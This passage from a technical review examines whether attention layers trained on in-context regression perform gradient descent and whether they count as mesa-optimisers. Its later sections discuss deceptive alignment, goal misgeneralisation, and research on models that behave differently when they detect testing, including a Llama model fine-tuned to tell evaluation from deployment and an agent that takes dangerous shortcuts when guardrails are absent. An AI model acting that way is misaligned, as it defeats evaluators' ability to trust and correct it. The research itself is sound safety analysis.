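Softmax layers matched gradient descent less closely than linear layers did. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a softmax layer with one attention head had a higher loss than a gradient step and much poorer alignment. Adding a second head removed most of the difference, but the alignment was still less precise than for the linear layer. LayerNorm, which standardises the numbers in each token, also worsened the loss and the alignment.

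The second head helps because softmax adds an unwanted constant. When the scores s_i are small, example i gets a weight of about (1 + s_i − s̄)/M, where s̄ is the average score. The 1 adds the average answer to the output for every query. Two heads can cancel this term by subtraction, and the trained heads' weights combined into a nearly diagonal key-query matrix, as the gradient step requires. But the −s̄ term remains. On the running prompt, it changes b from 5 to 5 − 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, which is the average of y_i x_i minus the product of the averages of y_i and x_i. The difference is small only in long prompts whose inputs average zero.

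Measuring how sensitive a layer's output at one token is to other tokens can show where the layer gets its information. Von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its answer in separate tokens and trained a two-layer network with softmax in the first layer. The network eventually matched one gradient step, not two. Just before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token. This suggests that the first layer copies each answer into the token that holds its input, and the second layer takes the gradient step.

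### Weights, new inputs and interventions

Averaging two networks' weights tests whether they reached the same solution, but only after correcting for scale. In one dimension, a network with c = 1 and B = ½ makes the same predictions as one with c = −1 and B = −½, but averaging their weights gives a network that predicts zero on every prompt. After this correction, the trained layer passed the test, as described earlier.

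The test can miss small differences. Layers with a = 0.45 and a = 0.55 average to a = ½, which has a lower loss than either. Comparing the weights entry by entry is stricter, and for one layer it is just as easy. In deeper networks, the layers' scales affect one another, and the simple correction that von Oswald and colleagues used worked in only some training runs.

They also changed the inputs, which were uniform between −1 and 1 in training. When they widened the range, the loss rose equally for the trained layer, the gradient step and the average of the two. This rules out least squares, because doubling the inputs doesn't affect it. The single layer and the gradient step agreed similarly well on normal, exponential and Laplace inputs.

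Their other change, multiplying w* by a constant, is much less informative. It multiplies every answer by that constant, and the predictions of any method that is linear in the answers are multiplied by it too. Gradient steps, least squares and ridge regression with a fixed penalty are all linear in the answers, so any two of them that agreed before the change will agree after it. In networks with more than two layers, the experimenters also clipped token values to between −10 and 10 after every layer, which limits the loss and could make two diverging methods look alike.

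Intervening on the update can distinguish methods without changing the distribution. On the running prompt, the layer with step size ½ predicts 7.5. If an experimenter sets the second example's value to zero inside the layer, the prediction loses that example's contribution of 6 and falls to 1.5. Least squares refitted to the remaining pair would still predict 6, so the intervention rules out least squares. But it can't distinguish a gradient step on R from exact minimisation of Q, the correlation objective with curvature Γ, because both predictions change by the same amount. Reversing an update, as Hu did in a trained test-time-training model, shows that the update's direction matters but doesn't identify the loss either.

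### Probes and replacement layers

The depth probes described earlier can succeed even if the network does not optimise anything, because later layers of almost any useful network make the final answer easier to recover. The probes therefore need controls. An experimenter can run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, or train them on shuffled targets. A stricter control applies a single probe to every layer, which works only if the layers improve a prediction that they all store in the same form. To find out whether the network uses the information, the experimenter has to alter that information and check that the output changes as expected.

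Probes are more informative when a theory predicts where they should fail. If a sequence model pairs each item with its predecessor, probes of its first layer should recover the previous item but little about older ones. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues found this in transformers trained on linear systems. When the system's state was only partly visible, a good prediction required several past items, and the probes could recover about four.

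They then replaced softmax layers in a trained transformer, one at a time, with linear attention layers trained to produce the same outputs. With enough input dimensions, replacing any layer except the first hardly raised the loss. This counts against a rival explanation, the induction head, which finds the most similar earlier item and copies what followed it, because picking out one match requires strongly nonlinear attention. The first layer did behave nonlinearly, as expected if it copies neighbouring items.

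The explicit solver was the mesa-layer. The experimenters trained a two-layer network from scratch, with one softmax layer followed by a mesa-layer. It predicted better than every other model in the study, including seven-layer transformers, so copying followed by least squares is enough to do the task well. But because this was a separately trained network, its success doesn't show that a transformer without a mesa-layer contains such a solver. The linear replacements are better evidence about the original transformer because the rest of its weights stayed the same.

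### The objection from linearity

The forum post that questioned the evidence from deeper networks also raises two basic objections. First, two models can have the same loss and make the same predictions without running the same algorithm. Second, one gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, so it is hardly surprising that a linear layer can express it. But the post credits von Oswald and colleagues with showing that training actually finds this solution.

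The first objection matters less for a single linear layer than for a deep network. The layer's prediction is a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt. If two such layers agree over a whole range of prompts, their polynomials have the same coefficients. A layer that matches the gradient-step construction over such a range must therefore have the same weights, up to the rescaling described earlier. Any other "algorithm" is a different description of the same multiplication. Deeper networks can produce equal outputs through different intermediate steps, so the objection still applies to them unless probes or interventions also support the proposed algorithm.

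The main point of the second objection is correct. A gradient step from zero is a sum of products that this layer can compute by design. The objection needs a small correction, though, because linear attention is not a linear function of its prompt. Doubling every number in the running prompt multiplies the prediction by eight, from 7.5 to 60.

Comparing the weights partly answers the objection. With ten input dimensions, 121 entries of the merged matrices affect the prediction, and the rescaling accounts for one of them. The construction fixes the other 120 except for a single step size. Most settings of those entries don't implement a plain gradient step, so finding one that does after training is informative, although the symmetry of the training data explains this result. The comparison doesn't settle which interpretation of those weights is right.

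### A protocol for an unknown layer

Suppose an unknown layer has two inputs and its output is the prediction, with no change of sign. The last row of W^PV is (0, 0, 4), and the first two columns of W^KQ have the rows (0.2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

1. Extract the products. Here c = 4 and B = diag(0.2, 1), while r and g are zero, so the layer returns w = Ab with A = diag(0.8, 4).
2. Check A for symmetry and sign. This one passes, so w = Ab minimises Q with Γ = A⁻¹ = diag(1.25, 0.25).
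3. Write each candidate as a complete rule, with an objective, an optimiser and a starting point. Let the candidates be exact minimisation of R, exact minimisation of Q, and one step on R from zero with preconditioner A.
4. Look for a prompt that separates them. With exact answers, minimising R gives w*, and the other two rules give ASw*. If S = diag(1.25, 0.25), then AS is the identity and all three agree, so that prompt is useless.
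5. Choose a prompt for which AS is far from the identity. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with answer 1, give S = diag(0.5, 0.5) and b = (0.5, 0.5). Minimising R gives (1, 1), while the other rules give (0.4, 2). For the query (0, 1), the predictions are 1 and 2.
6. Run the layer. It predicts 2, which excludes exact minimisation of R.

The two remaining candidates give the same prediction on every prompt, so only a second pass could separate them. Another step on R would move w to (0.64, 0) and change the prediction to 0, while the minimum of Q would stay at (0.4, 2) and the prediction would remain 2.

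The result of this test depends partly on a sign convention that has no effect on how well the layer does in training. Without intervention, the layer adds its first predictions to the context answers, which become 1.4 and 3. If we keep the query out of the sums, the second pass then predicts 8, which fits neither candidate. If the experimenter instead subtracts the predictions by hand, the answers become 0.6 and −1, and the second pass takes a step on R, but then the experimenter has supplied the errors that define R. A layer trained with the opposite sign convention, like the one that von Oswald and colleagues ran repeatedly, leaves the correct errors on its own.

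### Evidence from pretrained language models

A pretrained language model learns from ordinary text, not regression prompts, and nobody knows the ideal answer to most of its prompts. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that such models nevertheless learn from examples by a hidden form of gradient descent. If we drop the softmax, the attention output for a query vector q is

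(W_0 + Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q,

where W_0 comes from the query's own text, and k_i and v_i are the keys and values of the example tokens. The examples therefore act like an update to the matrix W_0. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients", but the formula is equally true of random values, so it doesn't imply that the update lowers a loss.

Their experiments compared prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. For prompting, the model saw up to 32 labelled examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning took one ordinary gradient step on each of the same examples, in the same order, and changed only the key and value matrices. Prompting also corrected 86% of the test cases that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger. The two methods' changes to the attention outputs had average cosine similarities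 of 0.186 and 0.225, compared with about zero for random changes.

The first result is weaker than it sounds because prompting was accurate anyway. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model recovered 91.8% of those cases but was 92.7% accurate on the whole dataset. On the second result, the forum post points out that any two changes that improve a model may resemble each other more than they resemble noise. Dai and colleagues also found that adding a momentum-like term to attention improved newly trained models. That term gives recent tokens extra weight, which could help even if attention isn't performing gradient descent.

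In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues found a flaw in the similarity measure. Suppose the output without examples is (1, 0, 0), and two unrelated changes turn it into (1, √3, 0) and (1, 0, √3). The changes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Dai and colleagues scaled every output to length 1 before measuring the changes, which gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Both now differ from the starting output by −0.5 in the first coordinate, so the similarity of the changes rises to 0.25, which is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported.

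Deutch and colleagues removed this scaling and added the missing control, an untrained model, which can't learn from examples in its prompt. They also compared changes in the attention weights.

| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Attention weights, trained | Attention weights, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
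| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The untrained model scored about as well as the trained one on similarity of attention outputs, so this similarity can't be evidence of a learned optimiser. Results for attention weights were more mixed, and the trained model scored clearly higher on SST5 and Subj.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on the layers before it, whereas fine-tuning changes each layer using gradients that come back through all the later ones. A version of gradient descent without this backward flow, in which every layer lowers its own prediction error, raised the average similarity of the outputs from 0.102 to 0.167. That is still low, and they caution that larger updates might explain part of the gain. They are challenging the claim that prompting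 imitates fine-tuning of the whole transformer. Their results don't rule out gradient descent on a small inner model, which is what the work on linear layers concerns.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish whether a transformer can simulate gradient descent from whether it does so after ordinary pretraining. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. These tokens overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between prompting and fine-tuning. This held whether they fine-tuned the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. They couldn't search every possible inner model, so the result excludes only the versions they tried.

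Shen and colleagues' argument from example order is strong against full-batch gradient descent, which gives the same result in any order. LLaMA's predictions varied considerably across ten orderings of eight examples. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order when it takes one step per example. Shen and colleagues did test such methods and found them less sensitive to order than prompting was, but causal masking is another possible source of prompting's sensitivity.

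Shen and colleagues also point out that the one-step construction would make over 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices zero, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This is weaker evidence, because rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its tokens can make the zero entries nonzero without changing what the network computes.

Language prompts also differ from regression prompts in what the examples must supply. After "France: Paris, Italy: Rome, Germany:", a model can answer "Berlin" only if it has already learned that Berlin is Germany's capital. The examples just indicate that the task is to name capitals. In the regression task, the examples are the only source of w*. Shen and colleagues likewise suggest that language models identify the task and then draw on prior knowledge. Their fine-tuned model needed far more data to improve. Its accuracy on a news-classification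 task rose from 42% with 8 examples to 69% with 512.

### Rewriting an update and descending a loss

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a context can act as a weight update even when the attention layer keeps its softmax. In a transformer block, a feed-forward network follows the attention layer. Let W be the network's first weight matrix, a the attention output without the context, and a + δ the output with it. The context then has the same effect as adding

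ΔW = Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²

to W, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). For example, let W be the identity, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 2). Then ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the updated matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), as the context would have done. Among all updates that reproduce this input to the network, ΔW has the smallest entries overall, measured by their sum of squares.

This identity holds for any prompt and for untrained weights (if a is not zero), and it still holds if a recurrent network replaces the attention layer. It therefore can't be evidence that training produced an optimiser. The update also generally depends on the query, so the context isn't equivalent to a single new set of weights that works for every query.

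Adding the context one token at a time gives a sequence of weight matrices, and Dherin and colleagues write each change between them as a step of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence can be written this way. Suppose a weight w goes from 1 to 4 and then to 2. With a step size of 1, the first change is a gradient step on the loss −3w, and the second is a gradient step on 2w. The first loss falls as w increases, while the second rises. We chose each loss after seeing the change, and could do the same for a random walk.

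To show that updates really descend a loss, an experimenter has to choose the loss before looking at the updates and use it for all of them. The least-squares loss on the context, which Dherin and colleagues recover for a linear layer with suitable weights, meets this standard. For a language model, a natural candidate would be its prediction error on the examples in the prompt. The experimenter could check whether successive updates lower this error, whether an untrained model's updates also lower it, and whether reversing the updates raises it.

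Dherin and colleagues compared their implicit updates with ordinary fine-tuning in a transformer trained on linear regression. The test loss fell in much the same way under both, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. The falling loss adds little evidence, because the implicit updates reproduce the transformer's predictions exactly, so their loss would fall as the transformer improved, whatever the mechanism. The similar directions are better evidence, but the experiment needs a control with an untrained model, the kind of control that undermined the earlier comparison in GPT models.

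## Whether the layer is a mesa-optimiser, and what follows for inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Accurate predictions can't show whether the linear layer meets this definition, so we have to examine how it computes them.

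### One layer, several layers and a built-in solver

Gradient descent counts as search under this definition, because Hubinger and colleagues give learning algorithms as examples of optimisers. A single linear layer is still a doubtful case, because it produces one candidate and never calculates how well that candidate scores. On the running prompt, it multiplies b = 5 by ½ and returns w = 2.5. On the prompt with inputs 2 and 3, the step raises R from 3.25 to about 16.5, and nothing the layer computes reflects the increase. The layer computes b, which gives the slope of R at w = 0, but it cannot evaluate R at any other w.

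A stack of linear layers fits the definition better, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. After a first step to w = 2.5, the context answers of 2 and 4 become errors of −0.5 and −1. These are negative, so the second layer lowers w to 1.875. R could be computed from these errors, but the network never adds up their squares. It also takes a fixed number of steps, whether or not they help.

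The mesa-layer is an optimiser in the sense that it has an explicit loss and a solver that finds its minimum. But its designers wrote the solver, and von Oswald and colleagues reserve the term "mesa-optimizer" for a process acquired through training. Hubinger and colleagues call this arrangement hard-coded optimisation and suggest that it might make learned optimisers less useful to a network. They add that a learned objective could still be wrong outside the training data. This applies to the mesa-layer, since training determines the keys and values that its loss compares.

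Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of when training should favour an optimiser. Suppose there are K kinds of task, each needing a different solution. Training can apply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. If the trained system applies x bits itself on every task, and building that ability costs f(x), each task receives

(P − f(x))/K + x.

Let P = 100 and f(x) = 20x. With 10 kinds of task, the best choice is x = 0, which gives each task 10 bits. With 100 kinds, the best choice is x = 5, which gives each task 5 bits, compared with 1 bit at x = 0. The regression task combines both situations. Every prompt has a new w*, so the layer must compute b when it sees the prompt. But the input covariance is the same for every prompt, so training can compute Γ⁻¹ once and store it.

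### The dispute over the label

AI safety researchers disagree about whether the regression results show real mesa-optimisers. The best argument that they do is that gradient descent is called optimisation when it trains a neural network, so it should also count as optimisation when it happens inside one. The results also weaken an argument against mesa-optimisation, that a learned optimiser would be too inefficient or too unlikely for training to find. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as a "concrete toy model" of the theory, but say the phenomenon needs more study outside controlled settings.

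The opposing view is that these networks only fit data. The usual fears about misaligned optimisers, for example that they would acquire resources or resist correction, concern objectives that score outputs by their consequences in the world. R scores w by its fit to a few numbers, so even a computer of unlimited power that minimised 1.25(w − 2)² would return 2 and stop.

The linear layer is also very far from what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well in training so that it can pursue another objective later. They list three conditions for it:

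- The system has an objective that extends across parameter updates.
- It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective.
- It expects the threat of modification to end.

The opposing view is right that these networks aren't dangerous, because R lasts for only one prompt and the layer models only a line through the data. But these limits don't show that the networks aren't optimisers, since ordinary gradient descent is an optimiser and doesn't model the consequences of its steps in the world either.

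A stricter proposal requires an optimiser to be a search that can be given a new target. A program that differentiates whatever function it receives would qualify, but one that computes a fixed formula that happens to be the gradient of something would not. Without this requirement, the word "optimiser" means very little, because any program optimises a function that is highest at the program's own output.

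The linear layer is a fixed formula, and no choice of weights would make it take a gradient step on, for example, the average absolute error. Each prompt sets a new target, but the kind of objective stays the same. If the answers change from 2 and 4 to 3 and 6, the minimum of R moves from 2 to 3 and the layer's w moves from 2.5 to 3.75.

Some networks can be retargeted, but only within a limited range of objectives. A network might switch between three losses in response to a cue in the prompt, or after a change to one internal number. MesaNet's solver accepts any penalty of the right form but can't minimise absolute error. Retargeting is still probably the most useful of these requirements, because it requires the objective to be a part of the network that researchers could find and change, and a single linear layer has no such part.

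### Two verdicts on doubled inputs

The choice of description matters most under covariate shift. Suppose that a layer trained on long prompts with Λ = I receives inputs twice as large as before. It now returns 4w*, as shown earlier. If it takes a gradient step on R, it has the right objective, because R is still lowest at w*, but its step is four times too long. If it minimises Q exactly, its objective is wrong, because Q is now lowest at 4w*. Hubinger and colleagues would then call it pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. The layer's weights, activations and predictions are consistent with both descriptions.

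Whether a single layer is inner-misaligned has no definite answer, and more measurements of that layer wouldn't provide one. The question only makes sense if the layer has an objective separate from its optimiser, and it doesn't.

The question would have an answer if the layer ran repeatedly in normal use, because descent on R would take w from 4w* to −8w*, while a minimiser of Q would stay at 4w*. An assumption about the form of the objective or about how well the layer optimises would also give it an answer, as described earlier.

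Another approach is to improve the system and see whether its behaviour gets better or worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of the world and a model of reward. Improving the world model would probably reduce failures of competence, but if the reward model were biased, it could make the behaviour worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. For the linear layer, we would first have to decide what to improve, because taking many small steps on R leads to w*, while using a better minimiser of Q changes nothing.

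Retraining with more layers avoids that decision, because training determines how the network uses them. Unmasked stacks trained on exact regression take steps on R, which is the best reason to attribute the error on doubled inputs to the optimiser. But the deeper stack is a different network, so the single layer may not share its objective.

For a layer trained on two noisy examples per prompt, R is the wrong objective, because minimising it exactly would give an infinite expected loss. One small step towards minimising it gives a loss of only 0.30. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment, where a system with the wrong objective does well because of a defect in how it optimises. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well as long as its world model wrongly treats the dirt it removes as destroyed.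 With a better world model, the robot would stop cleaning, just as the layer would do worse on noisy regression if it were better at minimising R.

### Comparison with goal misgeneralisation

Research on goal misgeneralisation starts from behaviour instead of an internal objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their abilities in a new environment but use them for the wrong goal. They trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

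Their formal definition depends on whether some reward function explains the agent's behaviour better than an unoptimised rule does. Suppose an agent moves right ten times in a row. A rule that picks left or right at random does this with probability 1/1,024. If we give a prior probability of 1/100 to an agent rewarded for reaching the right-hand end, that explanation is about ten times better than the random rule. But if we also give a prior of 1/50 to the rule "always move right", the unoptimised explanation is better. Levels with varied obstacles help to distinguish the two, because an agent that always moved right would soon get stuck.

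Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one of their examples, as in the regression task, the model learns from its prompt. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values. It handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering.

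Shah and colleagues look for three features in such cases, and the layer with doubled inputs arguably has all of them:

- The model does well in training and badly in the new setting. Here its predictions are four times too large.
- It keeps clear capabilities. Their provisional test is whether the model can quickly be tuned to do the intended task, and dividing the corner weight c by 4 is enough.
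- It does almost perfectly on some non-trivial task in the new setting. When all inputs have variance v, the layer's long-prompt prediction is the right answer multiplied by v.

The input variance v is 1 in training, so "predict the answer" and "predict the answer times the input variance" can't be told apart there, much as "reach the door" and "reach something red" can't be if every door in training is red. The second goal is contrived, and probably nobody would have proposed it without seeing the formula. But it isn't trivial, because the layer has to estimate w* to achieve it.

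Shah and colleagues don't require a model to represent its goal internally for it to count as a case of goal misgeneralisation. The layer can therefore count as one even though we can't say whether its internal objective is R or Q. An engineer couldn't use that classification to work out which internal part to fix.

Langosco and colleagues warn that failures of capability are hard to tell apart from failures of goal in supervised learning, which includes the regression task. In reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to the reward, but the layer has no such separation. The problem can also arise outside supervised learning. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that in realistic settings the wrong goal may itself cause capabilities to fail.

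The remedies also differ. Placing the coin at random in a few training levels works for CoinRun because the agent can learn the right goal, but when the input covariance is varied during training, a single linear attention layer learns only a compromise between the covariances.

### From the layer to inner alignment

An argument from this small system to a general concern about inner alignment needs five premises:

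1. Training can install an optimiser that nobody designed.
2. The optimiser's objective can differ from the training loss.
3. The training loss doesn't reveal the difference.
4. The weights can reveal it.
5. The lesson carries over to systems that act in the world.

Deep linear networks are good evidence for the first premise, although the training task requires regression, so it is no surprise to find a regression method inside. Von Oswald and colleagues concede that training a network directly on in-context regression "forces" it to learn in context. They partly answer this objection by training their own networks only to predict the next item of a sequence. But the sequences came mostly from linear systems, where least squares is an excellent method, so this shows that training can produce an optimiser but not that it usually does.

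Covariate shift is weak support for a difference in objectives, because whether the objectives differ depends on how they are described. The cubic answers and the false pairs are better examples, because even a perfect minimiser of R gives wrong predictions in both cases. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, the cubic task is a case of approximate alignment, where the system can't represent the base objective exactly. The false pairs resemble what they call proxy alignment, where the system optimises something that tracked the base objective in training, in this case fitting every neighbouring pair.

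Still, a single layer trained on cubic answers does as well as its architecture allows, so the right objective was not available for it to learn. In inner alignment, people worry most about training that produces a wrong objective when a right one was available. CoinRun is a clearer example of that failure.

On the third premise, two objectives that lead to the same outputs in training have the same loss. Hubinger and colleagues add that this can happen even when the data show which objective is correct. In their example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that the lamp is what counts, but an agent that maximises button presses behaves identically to one that maximises light, and training selects agents by what they do. The linear layer provides a partial objection, because some differences do raise its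 loss. On the cubic task, its mean squared error is 6, while the ideal is 0. We can see this gap only because we know the ideal, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

The fourth premise is weakest for a single layer. We can compute the layer's prediction on every possible prompt from its weights, but we still can't use them to decide between R and Q. With two or more layers, we can sometimes use the weights to rule out Q. For larger networks, the weights might contain the answer in a form that nobody can yet read.

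### What behaviour leaves open

If the weights are hard to read, researchers might hope to rely on tests of behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that such tests can't identify whether a model is aligned, under three assumptions:

- The tests cover a finite set of interactions.
- Models can respond to cues that are correlated with being tested.
- Some aligned and misaligned models behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere.

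The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption, so the theorem matters only if real models satisfy that assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, explicitly not a universal impossibility.

A simulation shows how large a difference can go undetected in testing. One agent always avoids lava, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when guardrails are missing. Every test layout had guardrails, and the first agent failed in 0.009% of test episodes and the second in 0.008%. In deployment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48.4%.

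Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described deployment. It did this perfectly on new questions when the instructions kept their original wording. When the instructions were reworded, it gave the correct label in only 15.9% of cases, and two thirds of its outputs weren't valid labels. So models with this kind of switch exist, but rewording the instructions would have exposed this one.

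The same paper gives an upper bound on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment. If the information available to the model reveals I nats about which situation it is in, the probability of any response can differ between the two by at most √(2I). This limit is 0.2 when I = 0.02, and when I = 0 the two distributions of responses must be the same. Making tests resemble deployment therefore makes them a better guide to deployed behaviour, even if it can't identify the model's objective.

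The assumption about hidden differences fails for a known linear layer, because enough well-chosen prompts determine its predictions on all others. In one dimension, with r and g known to be zero, one prompt is enough. If b·x_q = 15 and the layer predicts 7.5, the multiplier is ½. Large networks have no comparably simple formula.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of black-box testing can certify that a network will stay aligned after one more step of training. This is because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and the same training step can change what they compute in very different ways.

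The linear layer gives a small example. Let one layer have c = 1 and B = 0.5, and another have c = 10 and B = 0.05. Both have cB = 0.5, so they agree on every prompt. Now train each on the running prompt, where they predict 7.5 and the right answer is 6, for one step of size 0.001:

| | Before | Weights after the step | Prediction after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, B = 0.5 | 7.5 | c = 0.989, B = 0.4775 | 7.1 |
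| c = 10, B = 0.05 | 7.5 | c = 9.999, B = −0.175 | −26.2 |

Inspecting the layers' weights distinguishes them immediately, whereas no prompt would have done so beforehand. This gives some support to the fourth premise, although the evidence concerns a layer's future behaviour rather than its present objective. The theorem also shows only that fragile versions of a network exist, and ordinary training may rarely produce them.

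### Networks that plan

The linear layer takes no actions, and its predictions don't affect its next inputs. Networks that choose actions by predicting their consequences would provide better evidence for the fifth premise. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with an external search, but they studied the part of the network that proposes moves, without the search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the board, ran the network on the altered version, and copied the resulting activations for one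 square into the network's calculation for the original board. If this made the correct move much less likely, the original activations for that square held important information.

Changing one middle layer's activations on the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. In one attention head, removing the connection from the second move's square to the first move's square often did more damage than removing the other 4,095 connections. A simple probe could also read the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

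The interventions make this much stronger evidence than a probe alone, but Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Search also requires alternatives, so following one good line of play doesn't quite qualify. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

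Researchers have found similar evidence in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a recurrent network trained on the game solves 4.7% more levels if it first gets extra processing time. Many of its internal channels directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, soon or later.

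*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find predictions of the agent's future moves and their effects in two networks of this kind. In the less capable network, editing these plans changed the agent's behaviour significantly more often than random edits did. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested the causal role of plans on 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels, while another study used 200 handmade levels.

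These networks are closer to the optimisers in the definition than the linear layer is, because they represent future actions and use them to choose the next one. The experiments locate plans in the networks, but they don't produce a formula for the objective that could be compared with the training reward, as R can be compared with the query error.

Finding a planner also doesn't tell us what the whole network will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined chess puzzles that Leela's intermediate layers solved but its final output got wrong. They found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles chosen by the same criteria. The look-ahead worked normally in the failed puzzles, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones, and many of the correct moves were sacrifices. Adjusting the activations to put less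 weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same adjustment and failed 129 that it had solved without it. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment must do more than stop the last layers from overriding a correct answer.

Sandmann and colleagues then tested whether the training objective favoured the safe moves. Leela's network is trained to imitate the results of an external search, so they ran that search on the puzzles. On average it gave 93.1% of its weight to the correct move. The training objective therefore favoured the correct moves, and the network failed to follow it in positions that it had probably never seen in training. One could say that the network contains a good planner whose choice is overridden by later layers that favour safe moves,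 or that the network as a whole has learned an objective that favours them. Researchers can test the planner and the later layers separately, which they can't do with the linear layer. But predicting the network's move from the planner's objective alone would have given the wrong answer in every one of these puzzles.
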